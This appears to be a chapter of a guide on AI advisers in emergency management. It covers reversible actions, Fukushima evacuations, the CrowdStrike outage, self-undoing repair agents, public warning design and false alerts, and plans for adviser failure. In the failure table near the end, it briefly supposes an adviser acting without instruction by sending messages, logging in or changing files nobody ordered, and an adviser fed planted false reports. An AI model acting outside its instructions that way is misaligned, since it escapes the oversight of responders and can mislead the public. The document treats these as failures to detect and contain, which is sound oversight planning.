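| Undo steps | Compare the pump settings with the copy saved at 1:55. Reconnect one pumping station and watch it for 15 minutes. Then reconnect the others one at a time. |
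| Person responsible for undoing | The control-room supervisor, by name, with a named deputy |
| Signs that demand an early end | Water pressure falls below the safe minimum in any district, the hospital reports a weak supply, or a station has no trained operator |

The adviser can draft the form, point out blank fields and remind the commander half an hour before the order expires. The supervisor should read the undo steps before the commander signs, because a plan to reconnect the pumps is of little use if the only person with the password is off duty.

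The commander also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the order. Reopening a road automatically at 6:00 could send cars into floodwater, while leaving a hospital's power off until someone remembers it could kill patients. For the pumps, a sensible default would be to begin the undo steps at 6:00 unless the specialist has found evidence of an intruder. The commander needs to plan a response to the early signs too. For example, if the pressure falls while the intruder may still be present, the company might reconnect only the station that serves the hospital.

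Repeated extensions can cost more than doing nothing, even if each one seems worthwhile when it is approved. Whenever the specialist promises an answer within another four hours, a new hold has an expected cost of 17, compared with 30 for doing nothing. But four holds in a row cost 20, and the possible shutdown adds 12, for a total of 32. Before approving a third extension, the commander should ask what the specialist has learned so far and why the next four hours will be different.

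*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes security software that sorts its responses to attacks into reversible ones, such as cutting off a user's session, and irreversible ones, such as wiping data. It can carry out only reversible responses on its own, and each proposal must come with a script that reverses it. Such a script is a good idea for an adviser too, but if the model's proposal rests on a mistake about the system, the script may contain the same mistake. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that rollback, meaning a return to an earlier state, be a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction. An agency can test its procedure by practicing reconnecting one pump on an ordinary day.

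### Evacuating hospitals and care homes near Fukushima

Evacuation is not a reversible precaution for people who are very old or ill, even if they can go home when the danger passes, as the evacuations after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 show.

More than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* (2023). They died because the move, often by bus, interrupted their medical care. They had not received excessive doses of radiation.

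*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) examines five care homes in Minamisoma, between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant, where the government had told people to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. All five moved their residents because of fear of radiation and shortages of food, fuel and medical supplies. Of the 328 residents on the day of the earthquake, 75 had died by the end of the study, which followed most homes until about the end of the year. The death rate was 2.68 times the rate over the previous five years. At the earlier rate, roughly 28 residents would have died in the same period.

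The results differed greatly between homes. In a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, the death rate hardly changed, although residents travelled about 240 kilometres. This home had suitable vehicles and government support, and it moved its residents only once. Another home also had suitable vehicles and government support, but its death rate nearly quadrupled, perhaps because its residents were frailer to begin with. The other three homes evacuated without government support to places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on floor mattresses and went without medical supplies for three days.

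The first move was about twice as dangerous as later ones, although this may partly be because the frailest people had died before the later moves. Distance made no clear difference. *Long-term observation of mortality among inpatients evacuated from psychiatric hospitals in Fukushima* (2021) studied 777 patients and found that those who travelled further were less likely to die. Hospitals may have sent fitter patients further away, so this doesn't show that long journeys are safer, but it suggests that planners should worry less about distance than about care during the journey and on arrival.

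Nomura and colleagues had no comparable nursing homes whose residents had stayed, so they could not separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the earthquake and the shortages. They still concluded that evacuation was not the best way to save these residents' lives.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (2015) estimated how many days of life 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes would lose under each choice. Residents lost about 11,000 days in total, or roughly 58 days each, from the rapid evacuation in March. If everyone had stayed until a planned move in June, residents and staff would have lost a combined 27 days to radiation. They would have lost 1,100 days if each had received a dose of 20 millisieverts, about eight years' worth of average natural radiation, and 5,800 days at 100 millisieverts. The estimates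 for these alternatives include only harm from radiation, not any deaths that a later move or continuing shortages might have caused.

In terms of the water company example, staying indoors was a holding action that allowed very little harm. But nobody could be sure of this in March 2011, because the damaged reactors might still have released much more radioactive material and the SPEEDI forecasts could not show the dose. The homes also could not simply wait, because two had no heating and poor food supplies. A workable holding action would have meant bringing in food, fuel, medicine and staff while officials measured the radiation and prepared beds elsewhere. The early signs that it should end would have been radiation reaching a set level or supplies failing.

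If flood water or fire will reach a care home within hours, the residents have to leave, even though some may die because of the move. Planners can make the move safer by agreeing beforehand which home will take which residents and by keeping a spare set of each person's medicines packed.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 4:09 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time on 19 July 2024, it released a small update to help detect new kinds of attack on Windows computers. A fault in the company's checking software had let through an error in the update, and the computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's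 *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) explained that some of these kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, so their owners had to follow separate repair instructions. In many cases, a technician had to start each machine in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure its customers' losses.

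Asking the four questions before the release would have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike could withdraw the file in minutes, but only its customers could repair a crashed machine, and many needed days. The update also disabled the connection that CrowdStrike needed to send the correction. Emergency services can make the same mistake by shutting down a telephone network that they need for telling staff to switch it back on.

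Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to test withdrawing updates as well as releasing them, and to send each update to a small group of machines first. If it had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that later crashed, and stopped when they failed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million. These updates protect against new attacks, so releasing them in stages leaves the last machines unprotected for longer. A one-hour stage would usually add little risk, but the company might reasonably shorten it during a fast-moving attack.

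Emergency managers can also act in stages. A network operator can restore power to one district before the rest, and a city can try a new traffic diversion on one road. This works only if problems appear quickly in the first group and that group resembles the others. A successful evacuation of a rehabilitation home, for example, would be weak evidence that intensive care patients can be moved safely.

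### Repair agents that undo their own mistakes

Some researchers have built AI agents that repair computer systems on their own and undo any repair that fails. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for cloud services, which are programs that run across many connected machines. One part of the agent detects a failure, another looks for the cause, a third tries a repair and a fourth can undo it.

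Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates a severity score from the alarms, broken service guarantees and failed machines. If the score has not risen, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them in order and can try something else. It rejects any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup store instead of deleting it.

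In one of the paper's examples, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the score worsens from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state. In another, the score worsens from 12 to 18 during a repair and then improves to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. The design guarantees only that the system will be no worse after an attempt than before it. Customers may still suffer while the score is at 18 or 30, and the guarantee depends on the undo working perfectly.

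The ability to undo greatly improved STRATUS's results in a small test. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, it solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry, three when it could only retry, and two when it had a single attempt. Without undo, failed repairs apparently left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. STRATUS also solved half of a second set of 18 problems, but largely by restarting the failed parts, which made the artificial faults disappear. Its developers accept that restarting might not fix a real fault.

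*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later tested STRATUS on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of STRATUS's developers worked on the paper. STRATUS repaired 78.5 per cent of the failures, the highest rate of any agent in the test, which the researchers attribute to undoing and retrying. Its rate fell to 61.1 per cent when small, unrelated faults appeared at the same time, as they do in real systems, and to 30.8 per cent on new kinds of failure with such faults present. Claude Code, a general programming agent that used the same model, repaired about 76 per cent with or without the unrelated faults. The advantage of STRATUS's design is therefore much less clear than the first test suggested.

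The newer test also shows how undoing actions helps. When there were no distractions, STRATUS repaired 62 per cent of the failures it had first misdiagnosed, after almost four attempts on average. It could keep trying because a failed attempt did little harm, whereas a surgeon or a fire commander seldom gets four attempts.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, GuardedAct, which sends risky repairs to a person. It first tries each repair on a simulated copy of the system. It scores how easily people can undo each type of action, from 0.90 for restoring earlier settings to 0.10 for a restart, which can lose work in progress. It combines this score with the number and importance of the other services the action would disturb. A repair that scores at least 0.6 goes ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest.

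In 500 trials on one test application, GuardedAct restored service 87.4 per cent of the time and damaged 5.2 per cent of the services that had been working. When the model acted without GuardedAct's checks, the figures were 64 and 25.6 per cent. The checks added about eight seconds and sent 35 per cent of actions to a person. GuardedAct's score compares each repair with the most disruptive one under consideration, so a harmful repair can pass if the alternatives are worse. A fixed limit on acceptable damage would prevent this.

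Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines 128 public reports of people using recovery features in AI agents, mostly agents that write software. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Restoring an earlier state worked fully in one of 15 reports. One user asked an agent to undo a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. Most of the reports came from websites for reporting faults, so the true success rate is probably much higher. AI agents did most of the classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Even so, the reports show that an undo feature can work as designed and still leave the user with a loss.

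### Why software rollback carries over only partly

The repair agents work in unusually favourable conditions. A computer can restore its settings from a saved copy, but responders have no such way to restore a patient's condition. STRATUS also lets only one of its parts change the system at a time. In a flood, the police, the council and thousands of residents all act at once while the river keeps rising. A single severity score is hard to define when one option endangers care-home residents and another endangers the crew who would rescue them.

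Software has the same difficulty once its effects leave the computer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that effects that have already reached outside services, such as payments, still have to be dealt with after a saved state is restored. Engineers call the remedy compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. Hapuarachchi examined 38 agent systems in everyday use, and none offered compensation for the outside effects of an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. An emergency agency should therefore not expect to buy an adviser that can reliably undo or offset the effects of a bad decision.

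Some of the engineers' habits are still useful, and none of them requires the adviser to act on its own. Before crews change anything, they can record its current state, including the position of each valve. A hospital that has to move patients can record where each one went and which medicines went with them. Crews can make one change at a time and check the result before making the next. A commander can also ask for a version of an action that is easier to undo, just as STRATUS moves a file instead of deleting it. For example, a hospital facing a possible flood might move patients to a higher floor before sending anyone to another site, provided the lifts, oxygen and power will last and there will still be time to leave if the water keeps rising.

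## Warning the public

Unlike closing a road or disconnecting a pump, a warning can't be undone once people have read it, and some of them will already be driving to a shelter. The public can't see the responders' situation picture, so a warning has to make sense by itself. An AI adviser can draft one in seconds, which helps officials who write badly under pressure. But the best-documented failures happened because someone sent a message by mistake, sent it to the wrong area or took too long to correct it.

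### From the decision to the cancellation

In the United States, thousands of authorised agencies can send alerts to phones, radio and television through a system that FEMA runs. *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), a set of rules and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, describes how the system works now. The nine steps below fit that system, but most would apply anywhere.

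1. **Decide that a warning is needed.** The commander decides, preferably using criteria written beforehand, such as a river height. The adviser can point out when the river reaches it.
2. **Fix the area.** Someone who understands the hazard sets the boundary. Los Angeles County (2025), in a letter to Congress, explained that it uses standard evacuation zones because drawing areas by hand during a fire was slow and led to errors.
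3. **Draft the message.** The adviser fills in an agreed template and leaves a blank wherever it has no confirmed fact.
4. **Check the facts and the map.** A person rings the shelter to confirm that it is open, and checks that the places in the text lie inside the boundary. Someone who reads the language checks each translation.
5. **Approve it.** The commander approves the exact words and the exact area together. Any later change needs a new approval.
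6. **Send it.** A trained operator does this. The adviser has no login for the alerting system, so it cannot send a message that nobody ordered.
7. **Confirm receipt.** One colleague inside the area and one outside it report what has appeared on their phones. Some residents will get nothing because their phones are off or they have opted out, so police may still have to knock on doors.
8. **Update it.** Each message gives the time of the next one. Verizon told the FCC in 2021 that it repeated an alert only once, after a minute, so a driver who arrived ten minutes later might never have seen it.
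9. **Cancel it.** When the danger has passed, officials tell people so through every channel that carried the warning.

Phone companies must deliver an alert to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, but the rule exempts older phones and networks, and phones with location services turned off. The FCC has proposed ending these exemptions. While they remain, some people outside the area will receive even a perfectly targeted alert, so the text has to say where the alert applies.

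### What a warning has to contain

Researchers who study warnings want every message to cover five items.

- **Source.** A named agency gives people a reason to believe the message and somewhere to check it.
- **Hazard.** People can protect themselves better if they know what is coming. In an experiment with 579 residents of Sacramento, California, Olson, Walpole and colleagues, in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, found that naming the hazard and its signs improved understanding of alerts about wildfires, dam failures and civil disturbances.
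- **Location.** Readers need to know whether they are in danger. Street names and landmarks work better than "your area", which anyone can take to mean their own.
- **What to do.** The instruction should need no interpretation. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example from a simulation in which people in the "ERZ" must start "SIP protocols". Few residents would know that the second phrase means staying indoors.
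- **By when.** Someone with two hours can collect a child from school, but someone with ten minutes may have to leave at once. The time of issue also matters, because an old alert can look new.

The wording of an evacuation instruction can affect who survives. A few weeks after a 2017 wildfire near Montecito, California, heavy rain threatened to cause a mudslide. According to Grist, an American environmental news site, the county told people in the "voluntary evacuation zone" to be ready to leave, although most of them should have left immediately. The mudslide killed 23 people. Some residents took "voluntary" to mean they could stay, while others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. Sutton (2025), a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, told Congress that neighbouring areas still use different evacuation terms for similar instructions.

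She also helped develop *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), a collection of standard statements about each hazard and the action to take. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared a message built from these statements with complete and incomplete messages in the usual style. People who read the Lexicon version understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it. The researchers were testing their own tool, and they measured what people thought after reading a message, not whether they would leave home.

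Length limits have also been an obstacle. Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* found that 69.2 per cent of 6,080 American phone alerts sent between 2012 and April 2022 were in the older format, which allows only 90 characters. The current limit is 360, but phone companies must still carry a short version for old networks. The FCC has proposed retiring the short version.

### The San Juan River alert

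In October 2026 Grist published a comparison between a New Mexico county's alert to residents about flooding on the San Juan River and an AI revision of it. Sutton gave the alert to a model from EM1, a company that sells AI software to emergency managers, and the model rewrote it in a few seconds.

| Item | The official's text | The AI revision |
|---|---|---|
| Source | None | "San Juan County" |
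| Hazard | "Breeched banks. The water is rising." | "Floodwater is rising" |
| Location | None | A blank for the flooded place and another for the evacuation area |
| What to do | "EVACUATE NOW" | "LEAVE NOW for higher ground", and stay out of floodwater |
| By when | "NOW" | "NOW" |
| Shelter | McGee Park, for people, pets and "RV" | McGee Park, for people and pets |
| Further information | None | A blank for the official source |

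The revision is clearer, and its structure would prompt a hurried official to add what is missing. But nobody could send it until someone who knows the local facts had filled in the three blanks, two of which determine who should leave. The model was right to leave them empty instead of guessing.

It also made changes that an official would need to check. It dropped the reference to RVs, although people living in RVs by the river may have needed to know that the park would accept them. It added the instruction to seek higher ground, so someone has to confirm that McGee Park is above the flood and that residents can reach it without crossing water. Neither version gives a time of issue.

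The comparison is a little unfair to the official. The original has about 90 characters, the maximum for the older format, so its author may have been trying to fit that limit. The revision has about 240 characters even before its blanks are filled in. Sutton is also not a neutral judge, because EM1 trained the model on her research.

*CrisiText* (2025), which presents a dataset for training models to write warnings, found that models without official instructions could still learn to describe the threat but struggled to give accurate advice on what to do, the most important part of a warning. An agency should therefore supply its approved instructions for each hazard and have the adviser copy them unchanged.

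### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. people across Hawaii received a false alert that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency management agency was running an exercise during a shift change. The recording that started the exercise included the word "exercise" three times, but also the phrase "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The officer who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real.

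Nobody was supervising the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert. The day supervisor had assumed that the night shift would run the drill, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the Senate testimony of FCC official McGinnis (2018). The software made the mistake easier to make. TV Technology reported that staff used the same login for tests and live alerts, and saw no special wording when they were about to send a real one.

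The agency realised its mistake quickly, but the correction reached phones and televisions only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency told the governor at 8:09 and posted on social media at 8:20. The governor shared the post at 8:24 and attributed his delay to not knowing his Twitter password (MPR News, 2018). The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alarm. A correction saved in the alerting software would have been just as fast as an AI adviser, which could have drafted one in seconds.

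McGinnis concluded that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person thought the attack was real. Fowlkes (2018) reports in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the agency has since required two people to approve both tests and live alerts. As with any second check, the second person needs a separate source of information, such as a call to the supervisor.

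### Los Angeles County, 9 January 2025

While several wildfires burned around Los Angeles, county staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near one of them, the Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that the file marking the intended area had not reached the federal alerting system, and that the software did not warn staff it was missing.

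The software company, Genasys, believed a network disruption had stopped the file from uploading, but it could not reproduce the error. An independent review ordered by the county did not settle the question either, because it covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, as KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* explains.

Vague wording spread the confusion. The text referred to an evacuation warning "in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). A reader in Long Beach, miles from the fire, could not tell that the county had sent it to her by mistake.

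Staff cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Cancelling should stop an alert from reaching more phones, but it does not inform people who have already read it that it was wrong. A corrected message followed 20 minutes later. Some phones then kept receiving old alerts for days. The county initially heard that phone masts were resending stored messages as their power returned. Garcia's office instead blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique number for each message. The FCC has since proposed such a number so that phones can block duplicates.

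The commander's approval could not have caught this error, because the area looked right on the screen. Ordinary software could catch it after approval by comparing the boundary in the outgoing file with the approved one and blocking the alert if they differ. Genasys has added a prompt to warn the operator when an alert is about to go to the whole county. Blocking the alert would be safer, since a busy operator can click past a prompt, but staff would need a way to override the block if the whole county really were in danger. Naming the fire and the neighbourhood in the text would have reduced the harm even if the alert had still gone to the whole county.

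### Hurricane Isaias and other AI-made maps

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 and moved into Alabama. Associated Press' *Isaias moves north into Appalachians and mid-Atlantic; Southern California battered by Rachel* (2026) linked at least four deaths to it. An emergency manager in an Alabama county had asked a chatbot to help him draw attention to the risk there. He had published the result, an incorrect graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast.

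This account is second-hand. A meteorologist described the graphic to Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, and she told Grist. She did not say whether the graphic was corrected or whether anyone acted on it. If the emergency manager had called the local weather office before publishing it, a forecaster could have compared it with the official forecast and would probably have caught the error. He could also have republished the official map with a sentence about his own county.

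The National Weather Service has made a similar mistake, and the evidence for it is better. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency's office in Missoula, Montana, used AI to make the base map for a wind forecast. The map showed two Idaho towns that do not exist, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The office posted it on a Saturday and deleted it the following Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. The agency says it corrected the map quickly.

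In DeKalb County, Georgia, officials gave news outlets a map of suspected arson sites that showed roads in the wrong places. They would not confirm whether AI had made it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026). The county's own mapping team had not helped make the map, but it produced a replacement after the newspaper asked questions.

An image generator can produce a picture that looks like a map but may put places in the wrong locations. Mapping software should therefore draw every public map, and the adviser should write at most the caption. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, during which an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation.

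### Speed, trust and warning fatigue

The case for having AI draft alerts is strongest in small offices. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that an AI would probably write a better alert than an official who had last written one 15 years earlier and had phones ringing. He would still want control over sending the alert. EM1 has contracts with about a hundred agencies and school districts, but none of them yet uses its software to automate extreme weather alerts.

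Experiments on whether people trust AI-written messages have produced mixed results. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Matching warnings from both sources increased their trust and intention to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. So many people may keep following an AI service that still shows a higher alert level after an official has lowered it.

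The gap was smaller in a study of press releases about a corporate crisis. Readers rated the credibility of a human author at 4.40 out of 7 and that of an AI author at 4.11, according to PsyPost. This result may not apply to someone deciding whether to leave a flooded street.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin ran AI-written and human-written preparedness adverts on Facebook in February 2025. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reports that the AI-written adverts caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ones made people feel safer. More concern could be useful if it leads people to prepare. But the university's article gives no figures, and the adverts were about preparing for cold weather, so the results may not apply to live alerts. The team also had trouble with translation, particularly regional variations and words with no English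 equivalent.

None of these studies tested the arrangement proposed here, in which an AI drafts a warning and an official checks it and sends it in the agency's name. People may judge such a message mainly by the agency that sent it, and may feel deceived if they learn about the AI only after a mistake. *To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a planned experiment with 420 people, some of whom would see a hurricane alert with the wrong shelter address. The paper predicts that an AI's mistake will damage trust more than a person's, but reports no results. An agency can reduce the risk by publishing its policy on AI drafting in advance, which also saves space in the alert.

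Warning fatigue is the tendency to stop responding after too many warnings. Experts told Grist that chatbots could make it worse by letting officials send more alerts, faster. This concern is reasonable but only an opinion, and fear of fatigue can also do harm. ProPublica found that some American officials hesitate to send alerts because they worry about tiring the public or facing a backlash if the disaster never comes. It reported that officials in Kerr County, Texas, failed to adequately warn people about the July 2025 floods, including children asleep at summer camps.

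Criteria agreed in advance can help an official who is afraid to send a warning, because they make it easier to defend one that turns out to be unnecessary. Faster drafting does little to address that fear. The criteria also keep officials from lowering the threshold for an alert just because drafting has become easier. To limit alert fatigue, an agency can target each alert more precisely and record how many people received it without needing to act. Sending fewer alerts about real dangers would be a poor way to protect the public's trust.

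### Who approves messages in the British government

The crisis operating model published by Government Communications, the British government's central communications organisation, sets out who takes charge when central government becomes involved.

| Level | Examples | Who leads communications | Who approves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Significant | Severe weather, rail accident | The lead department's director of communications | The Prime Minister's Office signs off |
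| 2: Serious | Terrorist attack, major strikes | The Cabinet Office's director of communications, under direction from the Prime Minister's Office | Comms Silver |
| 3: Catastrophic | Deadly pandemic, nationwide power failure | The permanent secretary for Government Communications, under direction from the Prime Minister's Office | Comms Silver |

Comms Silver, the senior operational lead, chairs the daily meetings and approves communications. Anything Silver cannot settle goes to Comms Gold, the official named as leader at levels 2 and 3. Every message can therefore be traced to an identifiable person, which does not seem to have been true of DeKalb County's map.

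In the model, two people share the Silver role in shifts. The teams around them have 46 people at level 2 and 95 at level 3, including press officers, digital staff and administrators. If AI drafting doubled the number of messages these teams produced, Silver would need the previously suggested hourly limit on approvals.

Requiring the Prime Minister's Office to approve messages makes more sense for press statements than for urgent warnings, such as telling people to leave a street before it floods. Responders therefore need authority, agreed beforehand, to send these warnings themselves.

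### A correction written in advance

McGinnis told the Senate that the FCC would advise agencies to write down how they will respond to a false alert, and to send the correction over the same systems as the alert. Hawaii's first correction went out on social media, so people who had seen only the phone alert could have waited another 25 minutes to learn that the alert was false.

The commander can approve the wording of a correction before any emergency and name the supervisors who may send it. A supervisor would first confirm the error with whoever monitors the hazard, then fill in the blanks and have a second person read the result. The original advice should stand until the error is confirmed, because withdrawing a true warning could kill people. Other responders also need the separate recall notice used for the situation picture.

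The template needs three versions because a false alarm, a wrong area and a wrong instruction require different advice. The words in brackets are blanks to fill in, and each version is short enough to stay within 360 characters once real names are added.

| What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|
| There is no danger | (Agency), (time and date). FALSE ALARM. There is no (hazard) in (place). We sent the (time) alert by mistake. You do not need to (action). If you left home or took shelter because of it, you can return. Updates: (web address). |
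| The alert reached the wrong area | (Agency), (time and date). CORRECTION. The (time) alert about (hazard) is ONLY for (place and boundary roads). If you are there, (action) by (time). If you are elsewhere, ignore that alert but follow any others for your area. Map: (web address). |
| The danger is real but the advice was wrong | (Agency), (time and date). CORRECTION. The (hazard) in (place) is REAL. Do NOT go to (wrong place or road). Go to (right place) by (safe route) before (time). Updates: (web address). |

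## When the adviser fails or becomes part of the emergency

Staff can switch to a fallback only if they notice that the adviser has failed. A blank screen is obvious, but a list of reports that stopped updating an hour ago is much harder to spot, and an adviser that has sent a message nobody ordered may appear to be working normally.

### Five failures and the first response to each

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. This division helps investigators, but staff seldom know the cause in the first ten minutes. A wrong road name in a summary could be the model's error or come from a planted false report. The table below therefore sorts failures by what staff can see, as nuclear plants' emergency procedures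 have done since Three Mile Island.

| Failure | Sign | First step | Who may suspend the adviser | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stops visibly | An error message, or no answer within a minute | Announce the time of its last output | Shift supervisor, who also starts the fallback | Paper forms and radio |
| It stops silently | A test report goes missing, or the screen is quiet while the phones are busy | Look at the original reports that have arrived since the last successful test | Anyone who uses it | Staff read the original reports |
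| It gives wrong answers | A statement does not match the report it cites | Mark the statement as disputed and check others of the same kind | Anyone who uses it, for that task | Staff write the summary themselves |
| Somebody feeds it false data | A person at the scene contradicts several similar reports | Disconnect the suspect source, keep a copy and telephone a witness | Planning officer or security lead | Staff use sources they have confirmed |
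| It acts without instruction | A message, login or changed file that nobody ordered | Cut its connections, cancel its passwords and save the logs | Anyone on duty, at once | Full fallback, and calls to anyone affected |

Under most of the table's entries, junior staff can suspend the adviser, because suspension is reversible. If an adviser that only drafts and recommends is off for an hour, the response will just be slower. A clerk who has to find the commander first will probably keep using a tool that seems wrong. Turning the adviser back on is riskier, so that should need the commander's approval.

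A nervous clerk could still switch off an adviser that is working well during the busiest hour of a flood. The supervisor can limit this by reviewing every suspension within ten minutes and, where possible, suspending only the affected task. If the adviser mistranslates Polish, it can probably still sort reports in English. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. If the adviser takes an action that nobody ordered, though, a full suspension is justified until someone knows what else it has done.

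Suspending the adviser can also disable other systems. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking the service, and what harm doing nothing would cause. A county should find out before an emergency whether disconnecting its adviser also disconnects the log of emergency calls.

### Silent alarms in the blackout of 2003

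On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost electricity. The blackout started in Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy ran its network from a control room in Akron. At 2:14 p.m. the software that raised alarms there stalled without any warning. The screens still showed data, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

The company's computer staff knew more than the operators did. At 2:41 the computer running the alarm software failed, and an automatic message alerted the computer staff. The system moved the stalled software to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. The staff restarted the main machine and by 3:08 believed they had fixed it. But the alarm software was still stalled, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

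Between 3:05 and 3:42 three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each pushing more power onto the remaining lines. The operators received no alarm for any of them, but they did receive telephone calls. At 2:32 a neighbouring company had asked about one of these three lines, which had briefly gone out of service a few minutes earlier, and later callers reported lost lines and strange voltages. Because the operators had seen no alarms, they were slow to believe the callers. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working until about 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the software stalled. Another major line failed at 4:06, and within minutes the blackout had spread across the region.

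A joint American and Canadian task force found several causes besides the software, including the trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network. The organisation that oversaw the region's grid also lacked information. An analyst there had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 might have prevented the wider collapse. Working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to consider this, but nobody knows whether they would have cut the demand.

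An agency can guard against the same kind of failure with a regular test signal. Every five minutes, ordinary software could send the adviser an invented report, labelled as a test, and check that it appears in the right list within two minutes. If it doesn't, a separate program sounds a buzzer, because a program that has stopped can't sound its own alarm. Staff would then learn of a complete failure within about seven minutes, compared with 88 minutes at FirstEnergy. The test covers only the route the invented report takes, so an adviser that reads emails and radio transcripts needs a test for each. The software must also keep the invented reports away from crews.

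FirstEnergy also lacked a separate display of its network, which would have shown the lost lines after the alarms failed. For an AI adviser, a simple counter is enough to start with. It takes its figures directly from the telephone and radio systems and shows how many reports have arrived through each channel and when the newest one arrived. If it shows 60 calls since 2:00 and the adviser's newest entry is from 1:50, anyone can see that the adviser is missing reports.

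The third safeguard is to check the adviser by telephone. When a caller reports something serious that the adviser does not show, staff should consider that either could be wrong and ring a second person who can see the event. Somebody should also ring the main fire station or hospital every hour to compare its latest information with the screen. This hourly call takes two minutes and can reveal a failure that the test signal misses, such as an adviser that receives every report but puts some in the wrong place.

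### When the provider stops

Most advisers need a network connection because they depend on a model that another company runs on its computers. If a flood cuts the network cable, a satellite link or a second mobile network can replace it, provided the backup does not share a cable or a mast with the original connection.

The provider may also have an outage. *OpenAI's Codex Coding Tool Reportedly Down for Some Users* (International Business Times Australia, July 2026) reported that an outage tracker had recorded warnings about OpenAI's services almost every day for several weeks. Many may have been minor, but a problem on 1 July lasted nearly six hours, almost half of a 12-hour operational period. It affected services in workspaces built to the US government's security standards, which shows that security certification does not guarantee availability.

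Buyers can easily misread a promise about availability. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time can still be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Those minutes could all fall in the first hour of a flood, and a later refund from the supplier would not help the people who needed the service then. An adviser may also depend on several services at once, such as an internet provider, a cloud company, a login system and the model itself. If each of these four is down for 43 minutes at a different time, the adviser is unavailable for nearly three hours that month.

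Developers also retire old models. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it released GPT-5. Many people complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Businesses that used the model through their own software kept their access, so how an agency buys a model can matter as much as which one it buys. An agency should ask for the retirement date before signing and avoid changing models during the flood season, because staff will need time to test the replacement.

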